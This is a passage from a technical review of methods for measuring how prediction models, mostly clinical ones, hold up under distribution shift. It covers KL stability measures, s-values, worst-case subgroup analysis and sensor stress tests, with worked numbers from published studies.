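For a limit of 30%, each wrong case needs 3.86 times the weight of a right one, and the stability is 0.154.

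These numbers measure how quickly evidence of a shift accumulates. After a shift of 0.012, it takes about 245 cases on average for the data to favour the new distribution over the old one by 20 to 1. After a shift of 0.154, it takes about 20. The same measure limits how often bad luck can look like a shift. If nothing has changed, the probability that m patients have an average loss of y or more is at most e^(−m × I(y)), or about 1 in 200,000 for 1,000 patients and a limit of 15%.

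When a loss can take many values, stability depends on the spread of the losses as well as their mean. If losses are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s, the stability is (y − μ)²/(2s²), so doubling the standard deviation without changing the mean cuts the stability to a quarter.

### Why the shift needs a restriction

A loss of 0 or 1 has no separate spread. If e is the model's error rate, the stability is always

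y × log(y/e) + (1 − y) × log[(1 − y)/(1 − e)],

which depends only on e and the chosen limit. Ranking models by this number gives the same order as ranking them by their held-out error rates, so the calculation adds nothing to the comparison. The shift behind it is also rather strange. It adds more of whichever cases the model gets wrong, and no hospital receives a wave of patients who have nothing in common except that a model misclassifies them.

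Namkoong and colleagues avoid this by choosing some features, Z, whose distribution may change, and holding the distribution of everything else fixed among people with the same Z. They replace each case's loss with the average loss among people who share its Z, then apply the same formula.

Suppose two models are each wrong about 10% of patients. The first is wrong about 10% of every group. The second is wrong about 55% of patients transferred from other hospitals, who make up a tenth of the total, and 5% of everyone else. If only the share of transferred patients can change, the first model's error rate stays at 10%, so its stability is infinite. The second model's error rate reaches 15% when transfers make up a fifth of patients, a shift of 0.044, and 30% when they make up half, a shift of 0.511. These shifts are larger than the 0.012 and 0.154 needed when any shift is allowed, because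 the restriction rules out smaller shifts that would raise the error rate as much.

### The health-survey experiment

Namkoong and colleagues tried the restricted measure on the National Health Interview Survey, an American household survey with 396 features per person. They took the position of an analyst in 2015 predicting which low-income people have visited a doctor's office in the past two weeks. The data run to 2018, so the researchers could check how the models performed after 2015.

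They trained three models on the 2015 data: a logistic regression, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and a LightGBM model (which adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors). They allowed shifts only in a short list of core features, including sex, education, working hours, overnight hospital stays and home visits by health professionals.

The procedure needs several separate sets of people. Namkoong and colleagues used 80% of the 2015 data for training and 10% for calibration. On another 5%, they trained a second model to predict, from the core features alone, how often the first model is wrong. They computed the stability on the last 5%, setting the error limit at 44.1%, roughly three times LightGBM's test error.

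| | Test error | Stability, any shift | Stability, core features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 14.87% | 0.244 | 0.638 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.240 | 0.965 |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.234 | 0.709 |

*Stability for an error limit of 44.1%. The test errors and the last column come from Namkoong and colleagues. The column for any shift follows from the test errors by the formula above.*

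LightGBM had the lowest test error and would have ranked first on the unrestricted measure, but it ranked last on the restricted one. In the survey's later years, the accuracy of the logistic regression and the random forest held up, while LightGBM's fell substantially. Its AUROC was also worse than theirs, so a badly placed threshold does not fully explain the drop. LightGBM relied too heavily on the number of home visits, whose distribution changed a lot between years.

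This is encouraging but not strong evidence, since a random guess would pick the worst of three models one time in three. The measure did poorly on the other comparison. It put the logistic regression well ahead of the random forest, 0.965 against 0.709, but the two performed similarly in later years. Namkoong and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest the measure may be too conservative for such fine distinctions.

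The analyst could not have seen the danger from the size of the numbers either. A shift of 0.638 is as large as the change when a group grows from 10% to 56% of the population. Most people would consider that unlikely within three years, so they would have judged all three models safe. The ranking was more useful than the absolute values.

The result depends heavily on which features the analyst names, and there is no established rule for choosing them. In the 2024 revision, Namkoong and colleagues use a longer list for their main result and move the original list to a discussion of limitations. Home visits appear on both lists. Researchers with the later data can see which feature changed, but an analyst in 2015 would have had to guess.

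The revision also helps to explain why the method worked. Namkoong and colleagues compared it with older measures that fix the size of the shift and compute the worst average loss. When applied to the log loss of each case, these measures wrongly rated LightGBM as much more stable than the logistic regression. When applied to the error rate given the core features, they ranked the models as successfully as the new measure did. This is expected mathematically, because for any one loss, the curve of the worst loss against the size of the shift is the inverse of the curve of the smallest shift against the limit on the loss, so the two contain the same information. The method apparently worked because of the restriction to core features. Starting from a tolerable loss makes the result easier to interpret but not more accurate.

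### High limits and missing cases

The estimate gets less reliable as the limit rises, because λ rises too and e^(λR) then grows faster with the loss. Suppose losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Raising the limit from 2 to 4 raises λ from 0.5 to 0.75 and the stability from 0.31 to 1.61. At a limit of 4, a patient with a loss of 10 gets about 1,800 times the weight of a patient with no loss, but only one patient in 22,000 has a loss that high. The estimate therefore depends on whether a few such patients happen to be in the test data.

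Namkoong and colleagues prove how quickly the estimation error shrinks as the number of test cases, n, grows. In this example, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for limits below 2, so halving it takes four times as much data. For a limit of 4, it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n^(1/4), so halving it takes about sixteen times as much. They also prove that no estimator has a better rate across all distributions with tails of this kind.

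The problem is less serious for error rates. The 2024 revision shows that the usual 1/√n rate applies to losses with light tails, which include all losses with an upper bound. Capping log loss would therefore also give this rate. But even with a bounded loss, a high limit puts most of the weight on a few groups, and the second model's estimated error rates for those groups may be poor. If that model smooths over a small group with a very high error rate, the estimated stability will be too high.

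Another experiment by Namkoong and colleagues suggests how unsteady the stability estimates can be. They simulated a queue in which waiting jobs incur costs, and compared three ways of deciding which job to serve next. A simple rule had a slightly higher average cost than a neural network but a higher stability, and it performed better under five simulated changes, such as a sudden rise in arrivals. However, the stability reported for serving jobs in order of arrival was 0.108 in the 2022 version of the paper and 0.039 in the 2024 version, although the limit was the same and the average costs differed by less than 1%. Changes to the simulation may explain some of the difference, but costs with long tails would make it unsurprising. In the 2024 version, the researchers add that the measure "is no panacea" and may give little information when the actual shift does not resemble the worst one.

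Collecting more data from the same source does not help with cases that the source never produces. If Q includes cases that are impossible under P, then D(Q‖P) is infinite, so the measure leaves out every such shift. For example, the straight-line model fitted to patients aged 40 and 60 was wrong at age 80, but no reweighting of the younger patients would reveal this. Namkoong and colleagues think the restriction matters little in practice, because a loss is a number and one can often assume that it has a long, continuous range. That deals with the mathematical problem, but nobody can work out the losses at age 80 from the younger patients.

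The restricted measure also leaves out any change in outcomes among people with the same core features. If asthma is a core feature in the pneumonia data, the measure covers an increase in the number of asthmatic patients but not a decision to stop giving them intensive care. Infinite stability, like the first model's in the example of transferred patients, means only that no new mix of the existing groups would push the loss past the limit.

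### Allowing corrupted values

Reweighting cannot create new values, so it does not cover faulty measurements. If every temperature in the test data is in Celsius, no set of weights will produce a Fahrenheit reading such as 98.6. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) extends the measure to cover both reweighting and changes to the values themselves. It uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total change.

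Each test case starts with its recorded features and a weight of 1. Its features can then move, and its weight can change to w, as long as the weights still average 1. The cost for one case is

θ₁ × w × (distance moved)² + θ₂ × (w log w − w + 1).

The stability criterion is the lowest average penalty at which the weighted average loss reaches the limit. Changing the recorded outcome has an infinite penalty, so the outcome labels never change.

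The constants θ₁ and θ₂ set the penalties for moving features and changing weights, respectively. If θ₁ is infinite, no features can move, and the criterion reduces to θ₂ times the Kullback-Leibler measure, because the second part of the cost averages out to the divergence. If θ₂ is infinite, the weights stay at 1 and only the features can move. Blanchet and colleagues keep 1/θ₁ + 1/θ₂ equal to 5 in their experiments, so lowering one penalty raises the other.

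This problem has a dual form too. With r for the limit on the loss, the criterion is the largest value, over all h ≥ 0, of

h × r − θ₂ × log E[exp(L(z)/θ₂)],

where L(z) is the largest value of h × loss(z′) − θ₁ × (distance from z to z′)² over all possible new positions z′. One can think of h as the price of a unit of loss. Each case moves to the position where the extra loss, at that price, most exceeds the cost of moving. The weights then tilt exponentially, as before.

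For a neural network, the search for the best z′ can get stuck because the loss may have many separate peaks. Blanchet and colleagues search by taking small steps uphill, as attackers do when they look for adversarial examples. If these steps miss the best z′, L(z) comes out too low and the model looks more stable than it is.

Unlike the unrestricted Kullback-Leibler measure, this criterion can distinguish between two models with the same error rate. Suppose each model is wrong about 10% of patients, only the features can change, and θ₁ is 0.2. Another 20% of patients would be misclassified if their features moved by 0.5 units under the first model, or by 1 unit under the second. The smallest shift that raises the error rate to 30% then has size 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.01 for the first model and 0.04 for the second. These sizes depend heavily on the units, and would change if one feature were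 in grams instead of kilograms.

### Comparing ways to train a model

Blanchet and colleagues used the criterion to compare three ways of training a small neural network. Ordinary training minimises the average loss. Adversarial training minimises the average loss after each case has moved to a more damaging position, with a penalty for the distance. Tilted training minimises

t × log E[exp(loss/t)],

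which gives more influence to cases with high losses, especially when t is small.

They trained the networks on census survey data from 2,000 Californians, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and evaluated them on another 2,000. Both alternatives to ordinary training produced more stable models. Adversarial training did better when the criterion put only a small penalty on changing features, and tilted training did better when the penalty on reweighting was small. The pattern was similar for predicting who has public health insurance and for predicting deaths among 6,882 Brazilian patients with COVID-19.

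Part of this agreement is expected, because adversarial training minimises almost the same quantity as L(z), and the tilted objective has the same form as the logarithm in the dual. The comparison confirms that the criterion responds to each kind of change as intended. Because the training and evaluation data came from the same source, it does not show that a model with a higher score will do better in another state or a later year.

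The limit in the income comparison was also extreme. Blanchet and colleagues chose an average log loss of 3.0, which is the loss of a model that gives every actual outcome a probability of 5%. A model that gives everyone a probability of 50% has a log loss of 0.69. A hospital or lender would stop using a model long before its loss reached 3.0, and the ranking could be different at a more realistic limit.

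Training against one kind of change gives limited protection against the other, so a hospital worried about faulty sensors might reasonably choose a different training method from one worried about a new mix of patients. Blanchet and colleagues also found that the estimates varied more between samples when only reweighting was possible, which fits the earlier result that tails are hard to estimate.

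The criterion can test one feature at a time by holding all the others fixed. In income prediction, with an error limit of 40%, both a logistic regression and a neural network were sensitive to the field that records whether a person is American Indian. The neural network was 82% accurate overall but only 72% accurate for the racial group on which it did worst. Adversarial training that moved only this field raised accuracy for the worst group more than training that moved all the racial fields.

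Sensitivity to a feature can be justified, though. For COVID-19 deaths, both models were very sensitive to age, which is a strong risk factor. Blanchet and colleagues needed a further check to show that the logistic regression relied on age too much. Its accuracy was high for patients under 40 and for those aged 70 or over, but it tended to predict survival for the young and death for the old whatever their symptoms. They also calculated its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases caught, and averaged it over the two outcomes. This score was much lower in these groups, and fitting a separate model to each age group improved it substantially.

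### When a shift overturns a conclusion

*The s-value* (Gupta and Rothenhäusler, 2021) applies the same approach to statistical conclusions, such as whether a treatment helps on average or whether a regression coefficient is positive. The method finds the closest distribution under which the estimated quantity would be zero. The s-value is e^(−D), where D is that distribution's divergence from the original. It ranges from 0 to 1, and a high value means a small shift could reverse the sign. For the average of a variable Z, the s-value is the minimum of E[e^(λZ)] over all λ, which is the earlier dual form in other notation.

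An s-value reflects how easily a change in the population could remove an effect, while a p-value reflects only the uncertainty from having a limited sample. Suppose a treatment lowers blood pressure by half a standard deviation on average, and the individual changes follow a normal distribution. The s-value is e^(−0.5²/2), or 0.88. With 10,000 patients the p-value would be practically zero, but the s-value would still be 0.88, because a modest change in the mix of patients could remove the average benefit.

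Gupta and Rothenhäusler illustrate the difference with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that Francis Anscombe published in 1973. Fitting a straight line to any of them gives a slope of 0.5 with a p-value of 0.002.

| Dataset | Shape | s-value, any shift | s-value, only X shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Points scattered around a line | 0.465 | 0 |
| 2 | Smooth curve | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Exact line with one outlier | 0 | 0 |
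| 4 | All but one point at the same X | 0 | 0 |

The second dataset is unstable because the slope of a line fitted to a curve depends on which values of X are common. The straight-line risk model had the same problem with age. In the fourth dataset, ten of the eleven points have the same value of X, so the slope depends entirely on the eleventh. No reweighting can bring the slope to zero, so the s-value is 0, the best possible score, even though no slope could be fitted without that one point. The s-value is no substitute for the influence function and the breakdown point, which measure the effect of individual bad values and would reveal this weakness.

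Based on their experience, Gupta and Rothenhäusler recommend treating values above 0.6 as a warning, though they say the cut-off should depend on how much shift one expects. That cut-off does not suit risk models. A model with a 10% error rate has a value of exactly 0.6 when the limit is 50%, so the rule would call it unstable at any lower limit.

When a regression has several coefficients, the s-value of any one of them is hard to calculate exactly. Gupta and Rothenhäusler offer a simpler calculation that can underestimate the s-value but not overestimate it. A high result is therefore good evidence that the coefficient is unstable, but a result near zero does not show that it is stable.

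Still, the formula is useful when an error rate is not enough, such as when judging whether one model is really better than another. Suppose only model A is right for 6% of patients and only model B is right for 4%, so A leads by two percentage points. Let Z be 1 when only A is right, −1 when only B is right, and 0 otherwise. The s-value is 0.998, so a shift of only 0.002 is enough to erase A's lead.

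Sensitivity can be just as fragile when the outcome is rare. A shift of 0.0008 would be enough to lower the Michigan sepsis alarm's sensitivity from 60% to 50%. Raising its overall error rate by ten percentage points, from about 18% to 28%, would take a shift of 0.030, more than 30 times as large. A hospital that cares about missed sepsis should therefore set its limit on sensitivity rather than overall error, and preferably restrict which features the shift may change.

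Versions of the s-value that let only one variable shift can also guide data collection. Gupta and Rothenhäusler describe an analyst who has evaluated a job programme in New York and wants to predict its effect in Boston. If the effect is unstable when the ages of job seekers change, the analyst can find out the average age of job seekers in Boston, reweight the New York data to match it with the smallest possible divergence, and estimate the effect again. The analyst needs only a few averages from Boston, not individual records.

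More recent work looks for the smallest damaging change to other assumptions. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (2026) does this for a single prediction. The method expands a set of distributions around the one a classifier has learned until a member of the set gives a different prediction. The size of the set at that point measures how robust the original prediction is. This could help a doctor who wants to know about one patient, whereas the stability measure describes a population.

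The change can also be in the analyst's choices. *Minimum Specification Perturbation* (2026) measures how far an analyst would have to move from the original specification of a causal analysis to overturn its result. In a simulation where effects of 0.7 or more counted as adequate, the resulting rule correctly certified all effects of 1.5 and none of 0.3. But it also certified none of the effects of exactly 0.7, so we can learn little about a moderate effect from its failure to pass.

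*Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) considers a change that the restricted measures exclude, where people with the same features have different outcomes in a new population. It adjusts the results of a randomised trial for the new mix of people and finds Λ*, the smallest shift in outcomes at which the data no longer rule out a treatment effect of zero. The method is for treatment effects, but a similar number for risk models would be valuable because it would cover cases like the change in treatment for asthmatic patients. People would still have to judge whether a shift of that size is plausible.

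## The worst-case subgroup in data already collected

A hospital's test data may contain patients who resemble those of another hospital. If doctors ordered a certain blood test for 30% of patients, an evaluator can pick out a subgroup in which 60% had the test and use it to estimate how a model would perform where doctors order the test twice as often. Many different subgroups would fit that description. A method that Subbaswamy and colleagues published in 2021 looks for the worst one. The user names the variables whose distribution stays fixed, the variables that may change, and the size of the subgroup as a share of the test data. The method then finds the subgroup of that size with the highest average loss. (The stability measure works the other way round, from a limit on the loss to the size of the shift.)

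### Two age groups

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are young and half are old, and doctors order a blood test for 20% of the young and 40% of the old. A model's average loss differs between the four resulting groups:

| | Share of all patients | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Young, tested | 10% | 0.30 |
| Old, tested | 20% | 0.20 |
| Old, not tested | 30% | 0.10 |
| Young, not tested | 40% | 0.05 |

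The average loss is 0.10 for the young, 0.14 for the old and 0.12 overall. To find the worst half of all patients, start at the top of the table and work down. The worst half consists of all the tested patients, who make up 30% of the total, and enough untested old patients to supply the other 20%. Its average loss is

(0.10 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.10) / 0.50 = 0.18.

But 80% of this subgroup is old, and every young patient in it has had the test. This is the wrong subgroup for a hospital that only wants to know what would happen if doctors changed their ordering habits.

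Taking the worst half of each age group separately keeps the age mix fixed. For the young, that half is the 20% with a test and another 30% without one, and its average loss is 0.15. For the old, it is the 40% with a test and another 10% without one, and its average loss is 0.18. The average loss across both halves is 0.165.

Both subgroups have a testing rate of 60%, twice the original rate. The unrestricted one has a higher loss because it also changes the mix of patients. Raising the share of old patients to 80% would increase the loss from 0.12 to 0.132 even if doctors ordered tests exactly as before. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) gives the general rule that the effect of a changed mix depends on how far the proportions move, how much the groups' losses differ, and whether the shift is towards the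 groups with higher losses. A hospital that saw only the figure of 0.18 could not tell how much of the increase came from a change in testing and how much from an older population.

### The formula and distributionally robust optimisation

Write Z for the variables that stay fixed, W for those that may change, and V for everything else. The distribution of the data is then

P(Z) × P(W|Z) × P(V|W, Z),

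and only the middle factor changes. In the example, Z is age and W is whether the patient had the test. Let μ(W, Z) be the average loss among patients with the same W and Z, and let s be the size of the subgroup. The worst-case loss is

R(s) = the largest value of E[h(W, Z) × μ(W, Z)] / s,

where h is the proportion of each kind of patient that goes into the subgroup. It must lie between 0 and 1, and its average must be s for every value of Z. This last condition makes the subgroup take the same share of every age group. With no fixed variables, the condition applies only to the patients as a whole, and if W contains all the features, the result is the worst covariate shift.

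Since h can't exceed 1, no kind of patient can become more than 1/s times as common among people with the same Z. With s = 0.5, the limit is twice as common. This cap connects the method to distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to do as well as possible on the worst distribution in some set around the training data. Here the set contains every distribution within the cap. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (2026) uses the same kind of cap to train a model, whereas Subbaswamy and colleagues only evaluate an existing one. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) wrongly describes their method as a way to find the model with the lowest loss in the worst subgroup.

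The assumption about future patients is the reverse of Huber's. In Huber's contamination model, the new data contain the old distribution, whereas here the old data contain the new one:

P = sQ + (1 − s)Q′,

where Q describes the future patients and Q′ everyone else. The cap also prevents the extreme weights that can arise with the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

### Estimating the worst-case loss

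The problem has a dual form that avoids a search over subgroups:

R(s) = E[(μ(W, Z) − η(Z))₊ / s + η(Z)].

The plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The cut-off η(Z) is chosen so that, among patients with the same Z, the share s with the highest expected losses all have losses at or above it. For the young patients in the example, the cut-off is 0.05, and the formula gives 0.20 × 0.25 / 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.15, as before.

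In real data, nobody observes μ. The evaluator sees only each patient's own loss, which is 0 or 1 if the loss is the error rate, and there may be only one patient with a particular combination of features. The algorithm therefore has to estimate μ and η:

1. Divide the test data into equal parts. The researchers used ten.
2. Set one part aside. On the other nine, fit a model that predicts a patient's loss from W and Z. Call its prediction m.
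3. On the same nine parts, fit a second model that predicts the cut-off from Z. Call its prediction c.
4. In the part set aside, assign every patient with m above c to the worst subgroup, so that h = 1 for these patients and 0 for the others.
5. For each patient in that part, compute [(m − c)₊ + h × (actual loss − m)] / s + c.
6. Do the same for each of the other parts and average the results over all patients.

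The term h × (actual loss − m) corrects a bias that arises because flexible models tend to smooth over small groups with unusual losses. Suppose the first model predicts a loss of 0.20 for the tested young patients, whose actual average is 0.30. Without the correction, the estimate for the young would be 0.11. The correction adds 0.20 × 0.10 / 0.5 = 0.04, which brings the estimate to 0.15.

For patients in the subgroup, m cancels out of the formula, so the first model only helps determine who belongs to the subgroup, and the losses come from the data. If the model's predictions are slightly wrong, it mostly misplaces patients near the cut-off, and swapping one of these for another hardly changes the average. This is why the error of the final estimate can shrink in proportion to 1/√n even if the errors of the two fitted models shrink only a little faster than 1/n^(1/3). The correction can't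 help if the first model smooths away a bad group entirely, because those patients then never enter the subgroup.

Subbaswamy and colleagues adapted this correction from *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (Jeong and Namkoong, 2020), which uses it to estimate a treatment's effect in the subgroup that benefits least. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) combines debiasing with a worst-case analysis for clinical trials.

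In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) study the same problem without fixed variables. They argue that the 2021 estimator isn't debiased, because it treats the cut-off as a separate unknown and the proof handles this incorrectly. They may be right about the proof, but the estimator itself seems sound. Raising the cut-off by a small amount d changes the expected estimate by d × (1 − share selected / s), plus a much smaller term for the patients who cross it. The first term is zero when the cut-off selects the intended share, s.

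In the example, all the untested young patients have the same expected loss, so no cut-off selects exactly half of the young. The algorithm breaks such ties by adding a tiny random number to each predicted loss. In the researchers' experiment this number was at most 0.00001, so it could change the worst-case loss by no more than that.

### The test-ordering experiment

Subbaswamy and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicts sepsis. They had records of 278,947 visits to one hospital's emergency department over four years, with sepsis in 2.1% of them. They held out 10,000 visits for evaluation and used the rest to train a random forest on 17 features covering vital signs, laboratory tests and demographics. In the evaluation, only test ordering could change. The distribution of age, sex and sepsis status stayed fixed, so every subgroup had about the same sepsis rate as the full data.

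A second hospital in the same network provided a check. Its patients were of similar ages, but its doctors ordered a lactate test for 23% of them, compared with 11% at the first hospital. In the first hospital's data, the worst-case subgroup with an ordering rate of 23% contained 39% of the patients. The model was less accurate at the second hospital, and its accuracy there was close to the estimate for this subgroup, well within the 95% confidence interval.

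This is a good result for a method that used no patients from the second hospital, though the researchers did need that hospital's ordering rate to choose the size of the subgroup. It is a little surprising that the actual accuracy came so close to the worst case, which should be a pessimistic estimate. Other differences between the hospitals may have contributed. The second hospital had a sepsis rate of 2.8%, and a model that never raised an alarm would lose 0.7 percentage points of accuracy from the difference in sepsis rates alone. That could matter because the whole effect of doubled test ordering was small.

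The researchers also trained a second random forest that was meant not to rely on which tests doctors ordered. They gave each visit a weight equal to one divided by the probability of its test orders, given the patient's sepsis status, age and sex. In the weighted data, orders are roughly unrelated to sepsis, so the model learns little from whether a doctor ordered a test but can still use the test's result. They then evaluated each model on its own worst-case subgroups. The second model's advantage grew as the subgroups shrank, but it was statistically significant only for subgroups of 10% or less.

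Subbaswamy and colleagues also compared the original random forest with qSOFA, a simple bedside score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness. The random forest was significantly more accurate at every subgroup size, even though the subgroups were the worst ones for the random forest and not for qSOFA. They conclude that the model is safe relative to the standard of care under many ordering patterns. That seems too strong, because they measured only accuracy, and a model that never raised an alarm would be about 98% accurate in each of these subgroups.

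The most useful finding is that the correlation between having sepsis and having a test ordered fell as the worst-case subgroups got smaller. Where doctors test nearly everyone, an order is no longer a sign that they suspect sepsis. The risk therefore comes from indiscriminate testing, and it is lower at a hospital that tests more patients but still chooses them carefully. Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest that a warning label for the model could include findings like this.

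These results can't simply be read as the effect of a new policy. In a causal graph, a change in P(W|Z) represents a policy change only if Z accounts for whatever else connects the doctors' decisions to the rest of the data. The researchers assumed that doctors ordered the test based only on sepsis status, age and sex, but doctors presumably also look at vital signs. If so, a subgroup with more tested patients will also have more patients with a racing pulse, whereas a new policy would change who gets the test without changing anyone's pulse.

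### Whether the worst case could happen

The worst subgroup may reflect a practice no hospital would follow. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) simulates a diagnostic model with 75% accuracy and lets test ordering change while the disease rate stays fixed. For any subgroup smaller than about 27% of patients, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. At least 27% of the healthy patients were tested and at least 27% of the sick ones were not, so there are enough of both to fill a smaller subgroup without changing the disease rate.

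Thams and colleagues propose describing the shift by a few numbers instead, such as the change in the log-odds of testing for sick and for healthy patients. Domain experts can then look at the worst case, say what is unrealistic about it, and tighten the limits.

| Changes allowed in testing | Worst case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original data | 75% |
| Any | All healthy and no sick patients tested | 16% |
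| Limited difference between sick and healthy | Nobody tested | 50% |
| Same limited change in log-odds for everyone | Less testing of both groups | 69% |

The estimated accuracy depends far more on the limits than on the model, which is the same in every row. A hospital learns very little from a worst-case figure unless the evaluator also describes the patients behind it. Subbaswamy and colleagues described them through the ordering rate and its correlation with sepsis. Thams and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary.

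The same problem affects the comparison between the two random forests. Doctors at the first hospital ordered the lactate test for 11% of patients, so in a subgroup of 10% of patients, nearly everyone without sepsis could have had the test. The second model's advantage was significant only at subgroup sizes that allow testing rates this high, and the other hospital's rate was far lower, at 23%.

Real shifts also tend to be milder than the worst case. *Beyond reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2025) analysed 680 studies in which 65 sites repeated experiments on 25 hypotheses from the social sciences. The researchers used the results at one site to predict an interval for the result at another. Intervals that adjusted only for participants' recorded characteristics missed the actual result too often. Worst-case intervals contained it often enough but were much too wide. Jin and colleagues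 got narrower intervals that were still reliable by assuming that many small, random factors cause the differences between sites, and that the shift in recorded characteristics indicates how large the hidden shift is likely to be.

These treatment effects came from sites that all tried to run the same experiment, and Jin and colleagues don't expect their assumption to hold everywhere. *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (2026) found that random shifts described several datasets well, but that describing data from NHANES, an American health survey, seemed to require a more systematic component too. A hospital's decision to test every emergency patient is a systematic shift, because it changes thousands of test orders in the same direction. A worst-case analysis seems most useful for deliberate changes like this, when the evaluator knows which variable will change but not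 how.

### Rare patients and missing ones

Measuring a model's performance in a small subgroup takes a lot of data. The worst 10% of the 10,000 visits in the sepsis experiment is 1,000 visits, of which only about 21 involve sepsis. If a model caught 60% of those patients, a 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from roughly 40% to 80%. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, a 2026 study of disagreement between clinical models, had enough data to find a clear signal among heart patients as a whole, but its estimates for smaller subgroups of these patients were much less certain.

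The obvious remedy is to choose a larger subgroup. Li and colleagues suggest basing its size on the smallest group the hospital wants to protect. In their data on doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, the least common racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up 5% of the total, so they would choose 5%. The guarantee then covers every group of at least that size that the chosen features can define, including combinations nobody thought to check.

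Alternatively, the hospital can set a limit on the loss and find the smallest subgroup size at which the worst case stays within it. In the example with two age groups, a limit of 0.15 gives a size of 60% if the age mix is fixed and 70% if it isn't. A hospital would want a much smaller number, because at these sizes the loss can exceed the limit in a subgroup containing most of the patients.

Like the restricted stability measure, the method can't assess situations that the data don't contain, or a change in risk among patients with the same features. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of emergency department records, which can't show how a model will perform in intensive care. Assessing either requires different data or a further assumption. The worst-case loss is therefore an upper limit only for shifts of the kind and size the user specified, among patients like those in the records.

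### Describing the patients in the worst subgroup

*A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024), a collaboration with staff of the US Food and Drug Administration, presents a procedure called AFISP. It turns the worst-case subgroup into short descriptions, which are more useful to a doctor than a list of several thousand patient numbers. AFISP first finds the largest worst-case subgroup in which the model's performance falls below a chosen limit. It then fits if-then rules that distinguish patients in the subgroup from everyone else, and tests whether the model does badly on the patients who match each rule.

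They applied AFISP to a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, using 60,998 admissions to five hospitals and 91 features, most of them other illnesses. The AUROC was 0.986 overall and 0.919 in the worst 5%. With the limit set at 0.944, the AUROC of a simpler model, AFISP selected the worst 10% and produced 13 subgroup descriptions. The lowest subgroup AUROC was 0.81, for 562 patients with both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease. Reviewing one feature at a time would have missed nine of the 13 subgroups.

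A low AUROC for a group, such as patients with both sepsis and respiratory failure, may only mean that those patients are hard to rank. The researchers' follow-up test is stronger evidence of a fault in the model. When they retrained the model with more patients who had anaemia and lung disease, its AUROC rose both for that group and overall, so more data could correct at least part of the gap. However, the gaps would probably be somewhat smaller in new patients, because the researchers found and measured the groups in the same records.

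An exhaustive search of 34,716 descriptions with at most two features found 748 groups with poor performance, including all 13. Many of the 748 overlapped heavily. In simulations with one planted bad group, the exhaustive search found it 95% of the time and AFISP 83%, a difference that could be due to chance. Exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. It may still be the safer choice for a model with a few dozen features if someone has time to read the results.

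Later methods look for other kinds of failure. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) repeatedly splits patients by their features to find groups in which a clinical model's calibration differs. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports accuracies from 0.61 to 0.91 in groups that an algorithm discovered. The lowest accuracy should be interpreted with care, because the model's own positive predictions define that group, so its specificity of 0.02 follows almost automatically. The result for a group of men with a high body mass index is more worrying, because the model's sensitivity was only 0.10, with an equally large margin of error, even though its accuracy was 0.89.

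*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) compares two datasets, one from before a change and one from after. It tests whether the model's performance has dropped unacceptably in any sufficiently large subgroup, and then which variables' shifts could explain the drop. Because it uses actual data from after the change, it can also detect a change in outcomes among patients with the same features, which the 2021 method assumes does not happen. But it can do so only after the change has affected some patients.

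## Stress tests before use and monitoring during use

A stress test creates cases that a hospital's records do not contain, such as readings from a faulty sensor. The evaluator takes test data with known outcomes, changes the inputs by an amount that could occur in practice, reruns the unchanged model and compares the results. D'Amour and colleagues did this by changing the times of day in kidney patients' records.

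### Shifting a glucose sensor

Many people with type 1 diabetes wear a sensor that estimates their blood glucose every five minutes. *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models* (Leung, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) tests a model that uses these readings to predict whether glucose will fall below 70 mg/dL, the threshold for hypoglycaemia, within the next hour. The data were about six months of readings from each of 225 adults. The model combines many small decision trees and uses 29 features, including the current reading, its rate of change and summaries of the past hour, day and week. On people outside the training data, its AUROC was 0.946. With the alarm threshold at a predicted probability of 50%, it caught 89.6% of the cases that led to hypoglycaemia and gave false alarms in 15.5% of the others.

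Differences between sensors and devices have historically shifted readings by up to 50 mg/dL. To simulate this, Leung and colleagues took 100,000 test cases, raised or lowered every reading by 5 or 20 mg/dL, recalculated the features and kept the original outcomes. This is a concept shift because the same recorded features now go with a different risk.

Shifting glucose readings by 5 mg/dL changed sensitivity and specificity by at most about 0.1. Leung and colleagues call this mild, but a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 80% would double the share of missed cases. Raising every reading by 20 mg/dL left the AUROC almost unchanged but cut sensitivity substantially. The AUROC barely changes because adding the same amount to everyone's readings hardly affects how they rank. Sensitivity falls because the alarm threshold stays the same while a person whose glucose is really 80 appears to be at a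 safer 100.

If every sensor were wrong by the same known amount, a lower threshold would restore the lost sensitivity. In practice, some sensors would read too high while others were accurate. The ranking would then get worse too, and no single threshold would work for everyone. Shifting every reading by the same amount is therefore a lenient test of AUROC.

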